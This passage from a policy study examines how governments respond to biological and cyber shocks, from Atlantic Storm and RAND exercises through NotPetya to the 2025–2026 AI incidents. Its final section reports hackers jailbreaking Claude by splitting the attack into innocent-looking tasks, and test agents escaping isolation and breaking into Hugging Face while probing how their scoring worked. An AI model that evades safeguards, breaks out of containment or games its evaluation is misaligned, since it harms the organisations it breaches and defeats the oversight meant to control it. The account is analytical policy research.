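CIDRAP News' *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine* (2005) draws on press reports to describe an exercise in which smallpox appeared in Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States. Some countries had enough vaccine for their whole populations, while Italy and Sweden could protect about 10 percent of their people and Turkey only 1 percent. Turkey demanded immediate help from its NATO allies. Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state playing the American president, replied that her public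 objected to sharing vaccine with countries that had not supported the war in Iraq.

The leaders begged one another to keep their borders open, because closures would spread panic and damage the economy. Germany and the Netherlands closed theirs anyway. This result was partly prompted, since the *Pre-scenario Briefing* (UPMC Center for Biosecurity, 2005) had suggested that leaders might discuss travel restrictions and border closures. The organisers had also collected real smallpox plans, most of which dealt mainly with domestic action and did not discuss neighbouring countries (UPMC Center for Biosecurity, 2005).

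The players eventually agreed, Albright reluctantly, that the World Health Organization should lead the response. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had run the organisation, warned that its budget was about the same as a medium-sized English hospital's. So the leaders chose an existing institution that lacked the resources for the job. They had no agreed procedure for dividing up the vaccine.

Atlantic Storm anticipated much of what governments did fifteen years later during COVID-19, which supports using exercises as evidence. It is less useful on arms control, because the players were nearly all from friendly countries and were deciding how to manage an epidemic, so nobody had to give up a weapon or let in a rival's inspectors.

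### The Munich exercises

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has run several exercises with the Munich Security Conference. In March 2021, 19 senior officials and experts considered a fictional attack in which terrorists spread an engineered strain of monkeypox that killed 270 million people within 18 months. The organisers again wrote the governments' behaviour into the scenario. Some countries restricted gatherings early, while others kept their economies open and had more deaths.

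In this exercise, the discussion did turn to common rules. The resulting proposals included better international early warning, a way to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin and a new body to reduce the risks of biological research. But NTI was already working on such a body, so the exercise is weak evidence that people without a preferred solution would arrive at the same one. Experts advising on an imaginary disaster also don't have to pay for the institutions they recommend or get them through a parliament.

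Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) reported on an NTI exercise with the conference on AI and biology. Their report considers the opportunities as well as the risks. This makes the problem more realistic, because a government that expects AI to help develop medicines has a reason to control who can use a tool instead of banning it.

### RAND's exercises on AI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The pandemic is therefore an accident under this report's definitions, although the exercises as a whole concern misuse.

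The participants' recommendations depended on how they answered a few contested questions, including whether AI fundamentally changes the biological threat or just makes existing attackers more effective, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better outbreak surveillance and earlier warning, which the United States could at least begin to build without anyone else's consent.

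The format of RAND's series encourages national answers because participants act as the most senior members of the US National Security Council and have to recommend an American response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, used the same format for four runs of a different crisis. No team represents China or Russia, so no one can answer a treaty proposal with a counter-offer. A fairer test would have separate teams for the rival governments, each with its own secrets and its own voters to consider.

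*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks that RAND's European branch held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale attacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake and damaging a national asset.

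In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it without the developer's supervision. The government could no longer control the danger by pressuring one company. Officials debated whether to share information about the attacks only with a few trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They thought international cooperation was necessary but found negotiations too slow during the crisis, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

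This fits the historical cases in which governments responded fastest when a treaty or a draft already existed. But an exercise that lasts a day or two will almost always end before a treaty could be agreed, since even the conventions on nuclear accidents took five months after Chernobyl. Such an exercise can show which measures ministers turn to first, but it provides little evidence of what they would sign a year later.

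Organisers also have to choose a crisis bad enough to hold everyone's attention, which may exaggerate the danger. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious". Their criticism applies better to the size of the imagined attacks than to the players' behaviour. A leader who won't share vaccine when millions might die would probably not share it in a smaller outbreak either, although there would be less pressure to hoard.

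### What the public would support

In a survey, unlike in an exercise, a researcher can show a report of an attack to a randomly chosen half of a large sample and compare their answers with the other half's. The ideal experiment would describe an AI-enabled attack and then ask people to choose between restrictions that their own country adopts alone and a treaty that includes rivals. No well-known experiment does this for AI, or for nuclear or biological weapons.

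In the most relevant experiment, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure, some of which killed people. Seeing an attack increased support for strict cybersecurity rules because it made people feel more threatened. The attack's severity affected which rules they preferred. The experiment supports the claim that an incident raises demand for regulation, but it covered only domestic policies, so it doesn't show whether people would also want a treaty.

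Herzog, Baron and Gibbons tested how 1,219 Americans responded to arguments against the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and to information about what other people thought. Both could reduce support for disarmament, but no group had a majority against it. The participants did not read about a nuclear attack, but the result is still relevant because after a real attack, a government that dislikes a proposed treaty would argue against it.

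Ordinary polls show that many Americans already want rules for AI. In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults, and 80 percent said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop the technology, 42 percent chose working with a broad coalition of allies and 14 percent chose working independently. Those who chose a coalition may have favored international cooperation in general, or they may have seen allies as a way to beat China.

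The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Respondents did not have to decide what to do if China refused to stop, which is the hard part for a government.

Neither poll measures the effect of an incident. But they suggest that, at least in the United States, a shock would mainly have to make AI matter more to voters than prices or immigration, rather than win over a hostile public. Governments might still not do what voters wanted, and voters may be satisfied with a national law that looks decisive.

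### What forecasters expect

Forecasts are more useful for judging the danger than for judging the response. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be 3 percent at the lower estimate and 14 percent at the higher one.

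The experts thought the annual risk would fall back to about 0.4 percent with both mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers and stronger safeguards on AI models, which developers would keep on their own servers instead of releasing for download. A country can adopt both measures alone, but an attacker could turn to a country that hasn't. The experts were estimating the effect of the measures once in place, so their figures are of little use in judging how likely governments are to agree on them.

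It is hard to know how much to trust these numbers, because forecasters learn from seeing many predictions succeed or fail, and epidemics of this kind are too rare to give them that experience. The estimates are best read as a record of what informed people believed in early 2025, including that precautions would remove most of the added risk.

### Would a warning shot work?

In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development set out eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The event must be likely and happen early enough for governments to act. People must feel the harm, which must be sudden and surprising. They must also see that AI was involved and turn against its further development. Finally, a suitable policy must be ready, but the supporters don't assess particular events on this criterion because it depends mostly on preparation.

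| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, because safeguards are imperfect | Plausible, though defenders may fix the weaknesses first |
| Early enough | Doubtful, because the disease could absorb governments' attention | Plausible, because attacks on infrastructure already happen |
| Harm that people feel | Yes | Yes, if essential services stop |
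| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain, because people may get used to attacks |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's contribution is exceptional |
| Clearly linked to AI | Doubtful | Likely |
| Turns people against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the disruption continues |

Attribution is the biggest problem in the pandemic scenario. Investigators might never find out where the disease came from, and the pathogen might show no sign that AI helped design it. The company that ran the model may have deleted its records of the conversations, or may prefer to hide them. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

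An attack on infrastructure would be easier to link to AI, for instance if the attackers wrote code faster than people can. But both events would give governments a reason to want more AI, to develop vaccines in one case and defend networks in the other. If a hostile state attacked the power grid, the public would probably be angrier at that state than at the technology. Supporters of a halt therefore think there may never be an event that produces an adequate response, and want governments to act now.

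*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reaches much the same conclusion and also argues for halting frontier development. Its main example is COVID-19. Even a small chance that laboratory research had caused millions of deaths might have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 such research continued with few restrictions worldwide. After an AI-assisted biological attack, companies could similarly claim that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

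People who make these arguments expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so they consider a response adequate only if it leads to a halt. If a biological attack led the United States and China to agree to screen DNA orders and limit access to the most dangerous AI tools, that would be a major multilateral restriction on misuse, but they would still consider it inadequate. Their pessimism about a halt therefore doesn't rule out more modest agreements.

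Leaving out whether a policy is ready also removes the factor that best explains fast responses in the past, such as the one to the Ghouta attack. *Will there be warning shots?* does consider preparation, conceding that even a minor AI disaster could set off a harsh response if officials had one ready. It compares this with the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. This is a worrying precedent for regulation because Iraq had not carried out the attacks.

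A long list of criteria can also make success look less likely than it is. If an event had a 70 percent chance of meeting each of the seven graded criteria, and these chances were independent, it would meet all seven only about 8 percent of the time. But the chances aren't independent, because a very destructive attack would be both more shocking and more surprising. A single event also doesn't have to bring about a response by itself. The 1963 test ban, for example, followed years of worry about fallout as well as the Cuban missile crisis.

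## Large cyberattacks before AI agents

Governments have not yet had to respond to an AI-assisted epidemic, but they have responded to several large cyberattacks, mostly with national measures and coordination among allies. They have also agreed on voluntary rules for states and on a treaty about cybercrime, but no treaty limits cyberattacks by states.

| Attack | Damage | Time to public attribution | Main national measures | Joint action |
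|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Three weeks of disruption to banks, media and government websites | Days, but without proof | Estonian cyber strategy | NATO cyber policy and research centre |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | About two years, in the press | Iran built up its cyber forces | None |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Hospitals and companies in over 150 countries | 7 months | US charges and sanctions | Joint attribution, EU sanctions |
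| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion | 4 days by Ukraine, almost 8 months by its allies | US sanctions and charges | Joint attribution, EU sanctions |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages and a $4.4 million ransom | 3 days | US security rules for pipelines | Counter Ransomware Initiative |

### Estonia and Stuxnet

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn. Over the next three weeks, attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that many stopped working. The foreign minister soon accused the Russian government, but the defence minister admitted that September that he couldn't be certain it was responsible. Russia refused to help investigators, and the only person convicted was an Estonian student, who paid a fine. NATO adopted its first cyber defence policy in January 2008 and opened a research centre in Tallinn that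 year. Estonia had proposed the centre before the attacks, so the attacks probably just sped up its creation.

Stuxnet was a worm, or self-spreading program, that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither has officially confirmed this. It was a deliberate and destructive attack, though people who wanted to stop an Iranian bomb would probably not call it misuse. Iran expanded its own cyber forces, and American officials blamed it for attacks on American banks that began soon afterwards. This fits the view that a successful attack makes a weapon more attractive, even to the victim.

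### WannaCry and a leaked American tool

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly developed and that an anonymous group had published a month before the attack. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

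The NSA's part in WannaCry embarrassed the US government. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding when to tell software companies about a flaw and when to keep it secret for spying. Microsoft's president had called for much more that February, before WannaCry. He proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would promise not to attack civilian targets and would report flaws instead of hoarding them, but no major power took up the idea.

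### NotPetya

The main negotiation on how international law applies to states' conduct online collapsed on 23 June 2017, four days before the NotPetya attack. The negotiators were a UN group of experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Cuba objected that the draft's references to self-defence and the laws of war would turn cyberspace into a battlefield. The American delegate complained that some governments seemed to want to act without constraints.

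The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to a program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. Once inside a company's network, it spread using passwords it found on infected machines and hacking tools leaked from the NSA. It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the files. The UK statement *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* describes the attack as disruption disguised as crime, aimed mainly at Ukraine's government, banks and energy companies.

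A multinational with one office in Ukraine could lose computers worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and lost around $300 million. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) put the total at about 200,000 computers.

The total cost of NotPetya is less certain. The $10 billion figure comes from a White House estimate that a former official confirmed to *Wired* in 2018, and news reports such as Ngày Nay's *Liên hợp quốc* still repeat it. Press estimates from early 2018 were closer to $1 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites a claim by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. That share probably refers to infected machines, because the largest known financial losses were at foreign companies.

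On 1 July 2017, Ukraine's security service accused Russia of the NotPetya cyberattack. Britain and the United States did the same on 15 February 2018, and the Australian Government (2018) followed the next day. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Russia "categorically" denied the accusation. Of the three allied statements, only the American one promised consequences, and Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) quotes an official who wouldn't say what they would be. A month later, the United States imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence, partly for NotPetya. In October 2020, it charged six of the agency's officers.

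The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions three years after NotPetya. EEAS's *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020), an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, describes travel bans and asset freezes against six people and three organisations over WannaCry, NotPetya and two other operations. For NotPetya, the EU listed only one Russian military unit, which presumably had little money in European banks to freeze. On 19 June 2017, eight days before NotPetya struck, EU ministers had already approved a plan for joint responses to cyberattacks, so the sanctions weren't purely a reaction to it.

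The United States also became more willing to launch cyberattacks. In 2018 it loosened the approval rules for offensive cyber operations and announced that it would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile hackers before they reached American networks. NotPetya was one reason for this change, and Russian interference in the 2016 election was another.

### Colonial Pipeline and the ransomware coalition

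In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations ran dry. Colonial paid the ransom, and the government later recovered about half of the money.

Within three days of the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the FBI named the criminal group DarkSide as responsible. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, though the criminals seemed to live in Russia. By the end of the month, American pipeline companies had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. Biden also issued a broader executive order that May, but officials had been drafting it because of the earlier SolarWinds spying operation.

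The attack also led to some cooperation between the United States and Russia. In June, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he wanted to be off limits to cyberattacks. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang, and an American official said that one of those arrested was behind the Colonial attack. As with Resolution 1540, neither country had to give up a weapon, but the cooperation still ended when Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests.

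The lasting joint response was the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States launched in October 2021 with about 30 countries, without Russia or China. Its members share information, help each other investigate and try to stop criminals from moving ransoms through cryptocurrency. In 2023 many of them said their governments should not pay ransoms. The initiative had 68 members by 2024, but no treaty binds them, and Russia, the gangs' most important refuge, is still not a member.

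### Export controls that caught the defenders

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group that includes Russia, agreed to control exports related to "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences to take data or run commands. They were responding to Western companies' sales of spying tools to governments that used them against dissidents, not to a large attack.

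The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, because a victim whose infected laptop crossed a border might otherwise have needed a licence. Controlling the technical knowledge was a problem because defenders need much of it too. Someone who finds a flaw often writes code to show that it can be exploited and sends that code to a software company abroad.

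When the United States published a draft rule in May 2015 to control exports of intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, security companies warned that they might need licences to warn foreign customers about an attack, or even to talk to their own staff overseas. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking competition in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. The US government shelved the draft and renegotiated the controls with the Arrangement's other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt disclosing software flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The United States did not issue its own version of the controls until 2021.

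Even the original controls would probably not have stopped NotPetya, because its makers used tools that were already on the internet, and the controls don't cover software that anyone can download. Export licensing works better against companies that sell software than against a military intelligence service.

### Voluntary norms and a permanent forum

An earlier UN expert group had more success in 2015, when 20 governments, again including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams or knowingly let anyone use their territory for harmful cyber operations. The General Assembly endorsed the report on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers cut off electricity to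 about 230,000 people in Ukraine.

After the talks failed in 2017, governments continued them in two parallel groups, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. At the end of 2025 the General Assembly set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary ones. At the forum's first substantive meeting, in July 2026, member states discussed threats, norms, international law and a directory of officials to contact in a crisis, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The forum also has two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it.

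States disagree mainly about whether any new rules should be binding. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia and several other countries want legal obligations, while most Western states, led by the United States, want voluntary norms. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Russia submitted a draft resolution at the UN in October 2026 that favoured a binding treaty built around national sovereignty. France replied that Russia's behaviour was incompatible with the principles it was advocating.

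Governments also disagree about who may attend the forum. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that governments kept out 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied. Russia objected to 43 of them, and one country's objection is enough to exclude an applicant. Kommersant adds that European countries blocked some Russian applicants.

### A treaty on cybercrime

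The UN Convention against Cybercrime is binding, but it deals with crime. Its members must outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud, and help each other obtain electronic evidence and extradite suspects. Russia began pushing for it well before the Colonial attack. The Budapest Convention, a European-led treaty on the same subject, dates from 2001 and has 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia never joined, objecting that a clause on cross-border access to data infringed sovereignty.

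The General Assembly adopted the new UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported that it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime noted that the signatories included Iran and North Korea as well as their adversaries, and expected the convention to get the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect before long.

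That was too optimistic. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the convention had 96 signatories but only three ratifications by 4 December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Canada, Germany and India signed during 2026, but the United States still hasn't.

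Critics fear that governments will use the treaty to pursue their opponents abroad. A country can ask for evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and in some countries that includes criticising the government. Other countries can refuse these requests, but some will not want to.

Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol and are due to meet in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that would add extremism and some offences involving historical content, and a Chinese one that would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The EU and Britain first want evidence of a gap in existing law. The members haven't yet agreed on rules for their meetings, partly because they disagree about the role of outside organisations.

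### Why NotPetya brought no treaty on state attacks

Slow attribution is the weakest explanation for the lack of a treaty. Alarm over NotPetya had almost eight months to fade, but several governments agreed on the culprit by February 2018 and still didn't propose a treaty. Attribution took three days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and governments again responded with national rules and a coalition that didn't include the main rivals. Difficulty with attribution may matter more for enforcement, because any state accused of breaking a ban could deny it, as Russia did after NotPetya.

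States' own use of cyberattack tools better explains why they did not ban them. The United States had apparently built Stuxnet and had lost control of code that its adversaries used in 2017. A ban would have deprived the United States, Russia and China of tools they used regularly. Rivals rarely accepted such losses over nuclear weapons either.

Governments also can't count cyber weapons. A copy fits on a memory stick, and companies use similar software to test their own defences. In the data set on 24 technologies, cyber weapons are in the group that is hardest to limit. But this explains only why there is no limit on possession. A rule against attacking power stations in peacetime doesn't require counting weapons, and governments had already written one in 2015, though they didn't make it binding.

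Russia, the state blamed for NotPetya, wants a cyber treaty, but many of the countries hit by the attack don't, and the reason seems to be largely political. Western governments suspect that Russia wants a treaty that would also restrict information it dislikes, and Russia's draft protocol on cybercrime gives them some grounds for this. They also see little point in a new promise from a government that they think is breaking its existing ones.

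The harm may also have been too small. NotPetya's ten billion dollars in damage was about 0.01 percent of world economic output in 2017, and no one is known to have died. Companies and their insurers absorbed most of the losses, though some insurers refused to pay because they considered NotPetya an act of war. A cyberattack that killed thousands might change governments' minds, but there has not been one, so this explanation is hard to test.

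Governments did respond to NotPetya together. Several countries accused Russia within days of one another, and EU sanctions need the consent of every member. The norms, which rivals had also accepted, gave these governments an agreed standard for saying that Russia had done something wrong. This counts against the view that each state simply looked after itself. But the norms came before NotPetya and are not binding, and both views of state behaviour would predict that allies would sanction an adversary.

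The record since then is also discouraging. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that states' behaviour has not meaningfully changed despite the agreed texts. In February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia within eleven weeks, much faster than after NotPetya. The prospect of a joint accusation evidently didn't deter that attack, though there is no way to count any attacks it did deter.

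## AI agents and AI-enabled hacking: responses in 2025 and 2026

The attacks on Estonia, Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline required skilled people at every stage. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, can now do much of that work. Some have also broken into other people's computers without anyone asking them to. Governments have responded mostly with national measures and voluntary promises, though the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

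### Deliberate attacks and runaway agents

The best-known misuse event is an espionage campaign that the American company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The hackers pretended to be testing defences for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check its account.

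In February 2026 the Israeli security company Gambit reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude for about a month to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit said the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the agencies denied any breach.

In the other kind of event, nobody ordered the attack. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency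 reported that Anthropic had admitted that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

The agents' break-ins were closer to accidents than to misuse, although the companies had chosen to test the agents on hacking. Nobody is known to have died in any of these events, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do after an attack that killed thousands. They are still the only evidence so far of how governments respond to harm from capable AI.

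### The responses by type

The last column shows whether each step was already under way before the incidents.

| Type | Date | Step | Binding? | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 1 January 2026 | California's law on AI safety incidents takes effect | Yes | Yes, signed in September 2025 |
| National | 12 June 2026 | US directive on two Anthropic models | Yes | Apparently not |
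| EU | 2 August 2026 | European Commission can enforce its power to demand information from AI developers | Yes | Yes, under a 2024 law |
| National | 30 September 2026 | US trade regulator confirms a probe of AI companies | Not in itself | Yes, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack |
| National | October 2026 | US Super Intelligence Force starts work | No | Apparently not |
| National | By November 2026 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Not yet | Unclear |
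| National | 16 November 2026 | US limits remote access to advanced chips | Yes | Extends older chip controls |
| Voluntary | 29 September 2026 | White House Accord with six companies | No | Unclear |
| Supplier group | 15 November 2026 | US and nine partners sign a declaration on AI supply chains | No | Yes, the group dates from December 2025 |
| Between rivals | 25 September 2026 | US-China channel for AI incidents | No | The dialogue was, the channel perhaps not |
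| Between rivals | 19 November 2026 | US-China understanding on human control of military AI | No | Builds on a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons |

### An export order against two models

The June directive was the most forceful of these steps, and no attack had prompted it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. The next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have jailbroken it, or defeated its safety controls. Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic had released it to fewer customers. The National Law Review describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

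The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law often treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as an export. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that separating users by nationality was impractical on a shared cloud service. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 available. The company called the order disproportionate and the weakness narrow, and said the government hadn't given it detailed written support for its position.

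The order kept Anthropic's strongest public models off the market only briefly. By 1 September the company had released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac.

Two days is fast even for a national measure. The problem of integration arose again, because companies everywhere had built the model into their products. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, but it also cut off ordinary businesses far beyond the United States.

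Such an order can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't apply to Chinese developers. It may also persuade other countries that relying on American AI is risky, giving them a reason to build their own. Britain drew a similar lesson when the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets in 1946.

### Which steps the incidents caused

Much of the other binding regulation predated the incidents and so was not a response to them, though the incidents may make it matter more. California's governor signed the state's law before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission's new enforcement powers started on a date EU lawmakers set in 2024.

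On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The confirmation followed a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents, but Axios reported that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing of the confirmation is therefore not enough to show that the probe was a response to those incidents.

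On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The vice-president defended working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

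CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. They are to form a monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. The incidents therefore probably shaped the Accord, though they may not have been the only reason for it.

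The same is probably true of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump put under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It began by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, deals more directly with misuse. It will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and individuals who use AI unlawfully, and it takes over the work of a task force from that January (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

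China has tightened its rules too. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that its internet regulator recently began to require safety tests, ways of tracing models and protections against loss of control. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that two Chinese ministries want to put 23 AI-related technologies on China's export-control list. The ministries cited the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. This concern is consistent with the summer's incidents, but China also has a commercial interest in keeping its best technology from competitors.

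### How Washington and Beijing agreed to a channel

Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue on AI before the July attack. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed this on 19 May, after their summit in Beijing. The newsletter aisafetychina reported that a Chinese scholar had proposed ways of communicating about AI incidents, partly because one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This proposal probably also predated the July attack, which made both it and the talks look urgent.

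On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal did not cover US controls on chip exports. Five days later the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and continue their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

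In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the alert mechanism still wasn't working in mid-November and that the governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials. A further round of talks was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

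The channel meets the first test for a wider agreement, because both leading rivals joined, but not the second, because neither government took on an enforceable duty. It came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while the 1963 hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. This speed is not very impressive, because the talks were already planned and neither side had to give up any AI systems or chips.

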